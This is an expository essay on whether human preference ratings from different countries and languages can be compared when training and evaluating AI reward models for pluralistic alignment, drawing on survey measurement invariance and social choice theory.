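Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the chance of choosing a is 50%. It rises to 73% if a's reward is 1 higher than b's, and to 95% if it is 3 higher.

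The formula has only one r, so it treats disagreement between people as random noise around a shared opinion. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the usual justification for the formula also assumes the noise has the same spread for every rater. This is an invariance assumption, though AI researchers rarely call it one.

Pluralistic alignment starts from the view that people's disagreements are often real and that AI systems should reflect them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this aim. A model could present the range of views people hold on an issue, adopt a particular group's perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a given population does. Of the 38 cases in their review where a study pursued one of these aims for a defined population, 17 involved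 countries or regions. This makes comparability more important, because someone who wants a model to represent Indians and Italians separately has to know which differences between their answers are real.

### Where the data come from

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to collect preferences from around the world. In late 2023, 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all wrote in English, and over 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

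GlobalOpinionQA, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2023, combines questions from Pew and the World Values Survey with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. It lets researchers compare a model's answers with national opinion, but it contains no judgements of AI outputs.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe a newer dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It records how people in five countries chose between AI replies. Two more datasets have appeared since. *compar:IA* (2026) presents a French government website where the public votes on pairs of chatbot replies. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn people's answers to a values survey into pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

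| Dataset | People | Countries | Language | What people did | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 | English | Scored up to four replies from 1 to 100 | 68,371 scored replies |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 66% not in English | Chose the best of four replies | 233,319 comparisons |
| compar:IA | Members of the public | Mainly French-speaking | 89% French | Chose between two unnamed models | 250,000 votes by February 2026 |
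| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 | English | Answered a values survey | About 500,000 synthetic pairs |

No one appears to have published a test of invariance across countries or languages for any of these datasets. Most would be hard to test because people in every country would have to judge the same things, whereas PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, as do visitors to the French site.

A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues would suit a test much better. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, from the five Community Alignment countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 professionally translated prompts and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had selected three of the replies to differ on a particular value. Replies to someone grieving, for example, might be religious, secular or a balance of the two. Because several prompts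 concern the same value, researchers could check whether a taste for traditional replies shows up equally strongly on each prompt in every country.

The same study found a problem that no invariance test can fix. When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary sampling to get four replies from a language model, only about 15% of the sets included a reply expressing traditional values. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. PRISM used ordinary sampling, so Indians and Americans could look alike in its data merely because they rarely saw replies they would rate differently.

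### What happens when countries use ratings differently

Suppose people in country A score every reply 10 points higher than people in country B who like it just as much. If four fifths of chatbot X's raters come from A and four fifths of chatbot Y's come from B, X's average will be 6 points higher even if the chatbots are equally good. This is the intercept problem from surveys. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) warned, before most of these datasets existed, that giving everyone the same scale doesn't make them use it the same way.

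The shift cancels if each person rates both chatbots and researchers look only at which one that person scored higher. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models this way, and they acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. But they also set a tie threshold of five points, so someone who uses only a narrow part of the slider will produce more ties and have less influence on the ranking.

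One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than among all participants, and another ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia. Some of these differences may be chance, since random samples of 100 people were too small to separate the top ten models reliably. Participants in different regions also asked about different things.

Asking people to choose instead of rate removes some of the differences in how they answer. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two methods for aesthetic judgements. When rating, annotators had average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. But choosing improved agreement only modestly. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at .78 to .92 for choices and .71 to .87 for ratings.

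### What pairwise choices still can't show

Choices have a scale problem of their own. Let u(a) be how much a group values answer a, and let s be the group's sensitivity, meaning how reliably its choices follow its preferences. The probability of choosing a is then:

P = σ(s × (u(a) − u(b)))

If a group values every answer 10 units more, the 10 units cancel in the subtraction. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise notes that the Bradley–Terry model recovers values only up to an added constant. But s doesn't cancel. Much like a loading in the factor model, it determines how strongly a given difference in opinion shows up in the answers. Because s only multiplies the preference, researchers can estimate the product of the two but neither one separately. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which gives each person their own sensitivity, also estimates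 only the product.

Suppose group A prefers answer a by 1 unit and has a sensitivity of 3, while group B prefers answer b by 1 unit and has a sensitivity of 1. Group A chooses answer a 95% of the time, and group B chooses it 27% of the time. If a developer pools equal numbers of choices from each group, answer a is chosen 61% of the time. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices would score answer a about 0.45 units above answer b, although the groups' preferences are equal and opposite.

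The same choices would also result if both groups had a sensitivity of 1 but group A felt three times as strongly.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a, if sensitivity is 3 and 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Preference for a, if sensitivity is 1 and 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Share of choices for a, in both cases | 95% | 27% | 61% |

If the second story is true, favouring a may be right for a developer who wants stronger feelings to count for more. If the first is true, group B has lost influence because its choices were noisier. Its members may have been reading in a second language, as many PRISM participants presumably were, or the difference between the answers may have been harder to see in their translation. We cannot tell from choices alone which story is true. Showing people the same pair again wouldn't help, because carelessness and weak feelings both make people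 change their answers.

Researchers can estimate sensitivity if they also assume that everyone shares the same underlying reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes this assumption and lets sensitivity vary with the rater's characteristics. A group whose choices are closer to 50–50 must then be less sensitive. The assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, where everyone wants the right answer. It is false in the example, where the groups want opposite things, and researchers studying national differences can't assume from the start that there are none.

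Some biases affect one kind of answer more than another, so they don't cancel in the subtraction. Hurried raters, for example, might pick the shorter reply. If they would prefer reply a by 1 unit after reading carefully, but their habit favours the shorter reply b by 1.5 units, they will choose a only 38% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model can fit such a habit perfectly and build it into the reward. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the model has learned what people value, just as a factor model can fit perfectly while a shared bias shifts a country's average. If the habit is more common in one country, it will look like a national preference for brevity.

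*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, the experiment on ethical principles in four countries, comes closest to an invariance test on choices about AI. The researchers tested whether one set of preferences and one sensitivity could describe all four countries, and rejected this (p < .001). But a difference in either preferences or sensitivity could produce this result, so the test doesn't show which differed.

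Lower sensitivity would shrink the gaps between principles but couldn't reverse their order, and the published estimates show a reversal. Australians valued avoiding harm above fairness by 0.19 units, while Chinese participants valued fairness above avoiding harm by 0.10, and each gap is more than twice its approximate standard error. Sensitivity therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. The countries' priorities may really differ, and the translated descriptions of the two principles may also have given them different appeal.

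### Raters who judge by different standards

Raters can use the same scale in the same way and still judge different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They call this a failure of measurement invariance. If Brazilians and Germans disagree about which reply is more helpful because they understand the word differently, the developer should first fix the question rather than train a separate model for each country.

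Ghafouri and colleagues test how consistent raters are. They found 683 cases in PRISM where someone had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This is a good reason to distrust individual scores. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect differences in raters' standards, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent. They recommend the tools survey researchers use, such as tests of differential item functioning and cognitive interviews.

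Forcing people to choose one answer can also make countries look more different than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) let 20 people in Malaysia mark every reply they found acceptable. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts a majority accepted more than one reply. The study is tiny, but the problem could easily arise elsewhere. Two publics might accept the same two replies and differ only slightly in which they like best. A dataset that records only the favourite would show that difference but not that both publics accept both replies.

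Developers often need more than a ranking of outputs by harm, because they have to decide which ones to block. A national habit of giving high scores can change that decision even if everyone ranks the outputs identically. If a developer blocks every output with an average harm score above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, raters who add half a point to every score will cause more outputs to be blocked.

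*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied how raters' use of such a scale varies by ethnicity, age and gender, though not by country. In one dataset, ordinary raters scored AI-generated images for harm, and trained raters followed guidelines to mark the same images safe or unsafe. Among East Asian and Latinx raters, a higher score was a less reliable sign that the trained raters would mark the image unsafe. These groups still distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as the others did.

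When Mishra and colleagues used the other ordinary raters as the standard instead of the trained ones, different groups stood out. Black raters' scores now matched the standard least. They may see harms that the other raters miss, and if so, developers need to know about the mismatch. Mishra and colleagues sensibly warn against using their method to exclude groups. Survey researchers face the same difficulty in choosing a standard, because they must decide which items to trust before they can call another item biased.

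Language can also confound comparisons between countries. To prevent this, *PALMs* (2026) used a language model to translate all the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian data into English before training a separate model for each Community Alignment country. But the raters had made their choices before the translation. If the Hindi replies were stiffly written and Indian raters chose the least awkward one, the English translation will hide the awkwardness and the choice will look like a cultural preference.

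### National surveys as training data and as a yardstick

PLURAL avoids having to recruit raters in many countries by starting from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 92 countries. For each of 2,000 respondents, a language model used the person's answers on a topic, such as the importance of family and work, to write a dilemma and two replies, presumably one the person would prefer and one they would reject.

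This gives the dataset far better samples than PRISM has, but it passes on any bias in the survey. Agarwal and colleagues report that a simple classifier identified a respondent's country, out of five, 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the synthetic replies. Guessing would give 20%. They take the first figure as evidence that the countries have distinct values, but a classifier would succeed just as well if the countries differed in how they use the answer scale or in how translators worded the questions.

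The human evaluation of models trained on PLURAL is more convincing because it doesn't reuse the survey. People in India, Brazil and Japan judged these models' replies more typical of their country's values than other models' replies. But the evaluation used the prompts on which the models' scores differed most, and people may judge a national stereotype typical even if it is inaccurate.

Researchers also use survey answers to evaluate models, by asking a model the survey questions and measuring how far its answers are from those of each country. In the Ipsos poll described earlier, Indians and Americans were equally likely to agree with a statement, but Indians more often agreed strongly. A model that answered exactly like the American public would be at least 14 percentage points off for India. If Indians simply say "strongly" more readily, training the model to close that gap would teach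 it a habit of answering surveys. This would help it predict survey results but would not give Indians an assistant that shares their views.

Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to check the sampling, question wording, date and weights of any national survey data they use. Those checks should also include a test of measurement invariance.

A model's own answers are unstable too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Although neither change affects a question's meaning, the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reordering the options could therefore make a model seem to move from one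 country's opinions to another's.

Asking the models to answer as people from a particular country didn't solve the problem. With one published prompt, the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.1 times the distance between different countries' answers. A prompt optimised for the task reduced this ratio to 1.9. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent, but anyone reporting such scores should vary the format and show how much the results change.

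Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed clear preferences when it had to choose between countries on a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. They conclude that the preferences came largely from the format. But the neutral answers may be no more revealing, because a model that has learned to avoid controversial statements would also give them. Survey researchers have the same difficulty interpreting answers from people who pick the middle of a scale.

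A model can even score well for a country without using any information about it, if the country's people are close to average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for all countries, near the middle of the scale on almost every cultural dimension. A model that answers 50 out of 100 for every country will be only 2 points off for a country whose true score is 52, but 30 points off for one at 80. The study therefore proposes a measure that accounts for this pull towards the average.

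*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for seven countries, including Chile and Mexico, on preference scores from PRISM and evaluates them on survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA. The Chileans in PRISM were online workers chatting in English about controversial topics, while survey organisations usually interview a cross-section of the public in the national language. If the Chilean reward model matches Chilean survey answers poorly, it may have failed to learn what the raters wanted, or the raters may have wanted something different from other Chileans. Researchers could find out which by asking the raters the survey questions.

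## What should pluralistic alignment do with preference data that cannot be compared?

Developers have to decide how a model will behave even when they can't show that ratings from different countries are comparable. How much the lack of comparability matters depends on how they combine the ratings, because some methods need a common scale while others need only each person's ranking of the options. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a joint decision, have worked out which methods need which information.

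### What each way of combining preferences requires

Modern social choice theory began in the 1950s with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group. Arrow required the rule to put a above b if everyone does, to decide between a and b using only people's rankings of those two, and not to let one person dictate the result. He proved that no rule meets all these requirements.

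The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this result, at least where the aim is to judge people's welfare, to a lack of information, since rankings don't show how strongly people feel or how well off they are. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include such information. Knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help without a common scale between people. If differences are comparable, so that one person's gain can be twice another's loss, a rule can add up gains and losses, as utilitarians do. If levels are comparable, a rule can give priority to whoever is worst off. If people's scales share only a zero point, a cruder rule can still pick the option that leaves the fewest people below zero.

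In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider richer information the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem. But Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both levels and differences of well-being can be compared between people, the possible rules must ignore a range of concerns about distribution.

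Sen's cases closely resemble the levels of measurement invariance.

| What people's scales share | Closest level of invariance | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Configural at most | Arrow's theorem applies |
| The unit | Metric | Adding up gains and losses |
| The unit and the zero | Scalar | Also priority to the worst off |

Suppose group A scores reply x at 80 and reply y at 60, while an equally large group B scores them at 40 and 50. The next table shows which reply a developer would choose if B's scores are accurate, and under each of two possible distortions.

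| Group B's real opinion of x and y | Choice by total score | Choice by the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50, as given | x (120 to 110) | y (50 to 40) |
| 70 and 80, because B scores everything 30 points too low | x (150 to 140) | x (70 to 60) |
| 30 and 60, because B uses a third of the range it should | y (120 to 110) | y (60 to 30) |

If a group scores every reply too low by the same amount, the choice between two replies by total score doesn't change, because both totals fall equally. A developer who chooses by total score therefore needs only a common unit across groups, which is less than a pollster needs to rank countries. Protecting the worse-off group also requires comparable levels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF as an alternative to pooling everyone's judgements. This method trains a model to do as well as possible for the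 group with the lowest reward, but choices reveal rewards only up to an added constant, and that constant can determine which group that is.

The parallel with invariance fails because a common scale for attitudes isn't a common scale for welfare. Even if a test could establish that a score of 80 means the same approval in India and Italy, a developer wouldn't know whether replies scored 80 do Indians and Italians equal good. People who are used to chatbots that work badly in their language may sincerely give a mediocre reply 80. That score measures their approval correctly, but it would be unfair to conclude that the model serves them as well as it serves pickier users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty in comparing someone who is content with cheap food and someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

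Invariance tests also compare groups, while Sen's conditions concern individuals, so equal loadings in India and Italy don't establish that any two Indians' ratings share a unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives a common unit from a definition of comparability instead of assuming one, but it finds that some combinations of people's preferences aren't comparable. Anyone who adds up ratings therefore makes the moral assumption that equal approval should count equally, which survey data can't confirm.

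### Adjusting the scores

The simplest adjustment is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Someone who scores everything high then has the same average as someone who scores everything low. *QoNext* (2025) did this with 15,768 ratings of AI outputs by more than 70 native speakers of Chinese and English. Standardising scores by country works the same way.

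Standardising scores assumes that raters have the same average opinion and equally strong preferences. If a model writes worse Hindi than English, Indians will score its replies lower, and standardising will remove that difference. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates weak preferences. Someone who gives two replies 50 and 52 ends up with the same standardised scores as someone who gives them 20 and 80. *DARC* (2026) standardises the scores of several reward models for each prompt before combining them. With one reward model per country, this would give countries with weak preferences on a prompt as much influence as countries with strong ones.

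Subtracting each rater's average is harmless when a developer is choosing between replies that everyone rated, but risky when people rated different replies, as in PRISM, because a low average could then come from either a harsh rater or bad replies.

Another option is to have everyone rate some of the same replies, as in surveys with anchoring vignettes, where everyone rates the same fictional characters. Suppose Germans rate a clearly bad reply 40 and a clearly good one 80, while Brazilians rate them 50 and 70. If Germans and Brazilians actually have the same opinion of each reply, one Brazilian point is worth two German points, and a Brazilian 65 corresponds to a German 70.

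The correction is only as accurate as that assumption. A reply with an obvious factual error is a better anchor than a religious condolence, because some publics will value the condolence more than others will. But a factual error shows only how people score accuracy, and Brazilians may use the scale differently when they score politeness.

Some developers already use shared examples, but they use them to teach all raters the same standard. Raters for *Z-Reward* (2026), a reward model for generated images, had 15 to 20 examples of each possible score to compare new images with. This makes scores more comparable, and it makes sense for judging whether an image matches its description, but on moral or political questions it would replace the raters' standards with the developer's.

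Developers can also estimate scoring habits and preferences together. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a shift and a stretch for each rater on a scale from 0 to 100 and pulls these estimates towards the average rater's, most strongly for raters with little data. For example, if raters' shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points and single scores have random error with a standard deviation of 20, the model would estimate a shift of 10 points after four scores, and 18 points after 36, for a rater who averages 20 points above the others.

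A joint model like this uses sparse data well, but it depends on assuming a common reward, as estimates of sensitivity do. More data won't remove the need for that assumption. With 10,000 ratings from a country, the model can estimate that country's shift precisely, but the shift could still reflect either generous scoring or real approval. Anchor replies could separate the two, if the public in every country values them equally.

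### Serving groups separately

If Indians and Italians each get their own model, developers don't have to compare the two groups' scores. A single model that adopts a perspective on request can replace many separate ones. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model steerable. The developer still has to combine the preferences of Indians who disagree with each other, so the problem remains within each group.

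People in at least some countries seem to prefer a model trained on PLURAL to the original model. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 72% probability that an evaluator in India would prefer the trained model, and 71% in Japan. The estimate for Brazil was 58%, and its difference from 50% could be due to chance.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested group-specific choices with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Their method learned from one simulated choice per person and served people different mixes of the coffees depending on their age, gender, expertise and other characteristics. For each group, they divided the average rating under that group's best single mix by the average rating the group actually got. The ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learned one mix for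 everyone. Serving all four coffees equally often gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with equal servings than with the single learned mix.

This is good evidence that a single policy can fail particular groups, but the exact figures depend on treating ratings as measures of welfare. If people in the same group use the scale differently, the group's average doesn't measure how well off its members are. The ratios also depend on which rating counts as zero, since adding a constant to every rating would bring all the ratios closer to 1.

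The main objection to steering is that it can produce stereotypes. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) notes that studies of cultural alignment usually check whether a model's average answer matches a group's average. A model could pass by treating every member of the group as the same typical person. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking that steering brings a model closer to the group's real answers and changes little on questions where groups agree.

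Steering also can't settle decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as which outputs to block worldwide.

### Voting instead of adding

Every voting rule gives up at least one of Arrow's requirements. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain that the usual solution is to let the group's ranking of two options depend partly on other options. Voting rules need only people's rankings, not a common scale, but different rules often give different results, as Conitzer and colleagues show in an example with 23 voters.

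| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the rule breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins.

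Now suppose a developer adds a paraphrase of B that every voter ranks just below B. First place is now worth three points, and B wins the Borda count with 47, ahead of C with 35, A with 32 and the paraphrase with 24. No voter has changed how they rank A, B and C. B gained a point from all 23 voters, while C gained one only from the 10 who preferred C to B.

Ordinary reward models have this weakness too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda counts, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and no restriction on the rewards. This is because fitting the model makes each reply's average predicted win rate match its real one, which is its Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that language models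 often generate many versions of the same answer, so rewards can depend on how many versions there are. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that have many close neighbours, but this requires a definition of "close".

A reply's Borda count is also its percentile among the options for each person, averaged across people. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a project on judging edited images, considered ordinary standardising unsuitable for its raters and used each rater's percentiles instead. Ranking and standardising are therefore closely related, and both lose information about how much people care.

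Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units per user, but 80% of users would vote against including the information.

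Ignoring strength of preference stops people from gaining influence by giving extreme scores, but they can still gain it in other ways, such as ranking their favourite's main rival last. Pooling choices also still favours groups that choose more consistently. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite preferences, counting each group's majority choice as one vote would produce a tie, but it would also ignore the minority in each group.

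### What can choices guarantee?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit a developer could lose by seeing choices instead of benefits. They define a method's distortion as the best possible average benefit divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that each reply gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with a sensitivity of β. If each person makes one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

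(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. When β is 5, even the best method might achieve only 39% of the possible average. Higher sensitivity weakens the guarantee because people with weak preferences then choose almost as consistently as people with strong ones.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit by looking for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a vote. With Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, it would give reply B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%, although C won the Borda count. When β is high, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reward learning is at least about twice this limit. It can be far larger when training also keeps the model close to its original version, as developers usually do.

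These results don't solve the comparability problem, because Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's benefits are on the same scale and that everyone has the same sensitivity. This rules out groups that choose less reliably than others. Brodkey and colleagues make the same assumption to prove their guarantees for groups.

Asking each person for more than one judgement may help more than a better voting rule. A single comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one split into two equal and strongly opposed camps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can distinguish such cases under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

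### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also present the main views people hold instead of choosing among them, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. This approach requires the least comparability because the developer needs to know which views exist, but not how strongly anyone holds them. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring both the share of people's views that the model includes and the share of the views it presents that people hold. The second measure matters because a model could cover every real view by listing many invented ones as well. Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can create false balance, in which a fringe view appears as respectable as a well-supported one.

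Distributional pluralism instead has the model give each answer as often as a population does. Answers must mean the same thing across groups, but they don't need a common unit. This approach is more useful for simulating a survey than for giving advice, since a harmful opinion that 30% of people hold would appear in 30% of replies. A model can also match the overall population while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an answer. A model that swaps the two percentages would still give the correct total of 50%, but it would be off by 60 percentage points for each group.

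Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that can also record disagreement, by predicting a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Using the proposed model and ranking replies by the bottom of their predicted range lowered this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method can show a developer where raters disagree, but not whether the cause is values, translation or carelessness.

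### Asking people to explain their ratings

Suppose Brazilians score a reply at 80 and Germans score it at 40. If raters from both countries discuss the scores, they might find that they understood the question differently. Or they might agree about what the reply does but disagree about whether that is good. In that case, the disagreement is real and the developer should keep it.

For such discussions, Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas Machine, which is an AI mediator, and online platforms that collect opinions from large numbers of people. But these tools mostly help people find common ground, and agreement doesn't make their ratings comparable. People may change their scores because they understand each other better, or because the most confident speakers were arguing in their first language. Collecting private ratings and written reasons before and after the discussion would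 help distinguish these causes. Since few people can take part, deliberation is better suited to interpreting ratings than to replacing them.

### Are countries the right groups?

A common objection is that countries are too diverse to treat as units. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found many people in each country on both sides of two major divides in values, including the one between traditional and secular outlooks. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) separates countries whose people appear to share one culture from those with several, and finds that how researchers group people affects the consensus that models capture.

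But nationality also matters. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measured how closely language models' answers matched those of individual Europeans. Country explained about as much of the variation as people's social and demographic characteristics did, and those characteristics couldn't account for the differences between countries.

Using smaller groups requires more data. In the bounds that Brodkey and colleagues prove, precision depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many total comparisons as for the whole population. Training a separate model for every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics could also require 1,024 models. Brodkey and colleagues' method avoids this by learning one policy for all the overlapping groups. Wu and Bodhwani suggest supplementing small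 groups' data with information from larger groups, provided that developers state their assumptions.

The objection to grouping people by language or country is much stronger for preferences than for measurement. A bad translation affects everyone who reads it, whatever their values, so these groups are sensible for detecting and correcting differences in how people use a scale. They are often a poor basis for deciding what people want, so a developer could correct scores by language and then group people by the preferences they express.

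### Choosing a method

Developers should first establish whether people understood the question in the same way, because if they didn't, no method of combining their answers will help. Developers should then establish whether everyone needs the same reply from the model. If not, they can avoid most comparisons between groups. For decisions that must be shared, the method of combining answers should require no more comparability than the developer can defend.

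| What the developer can defend | If everyone needs the same reply or rule | If replies can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Not even a shared understanding of the question | Rewrite the question and collect new data | The same |
| Only people's rankings | Use several voting rules, or present the main views | Use separate or steerable models |
| A shared meaning of "unacceptable" | Choose the option that the fewest people reject | Also exclude what each group rejects |
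| A common unit | Add up the ratings | Also let small groups borrow from larger ones |
| A common unit and comparable levels | Also protect the worst off, or set a common threshold for harm | Also compare how well the model serves each group |

Developers will often be unsure which row applies. They can then repeat the analysis under different assumptions, for instance by doubling one country's differences between replies or adding ten points to all its scores. If the same reply wins each time, the lack of comparability doesn't affect the decision.

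For example, a developer might need a default reply to a grieving user but have data from five countries that show only how people rank a religious, a secular and a balanced reply. If the balanced reply wins under every reasonable voting rule, it is a sensible default. If the winner depends on the rule, the model could ask the user which kind they prefer.
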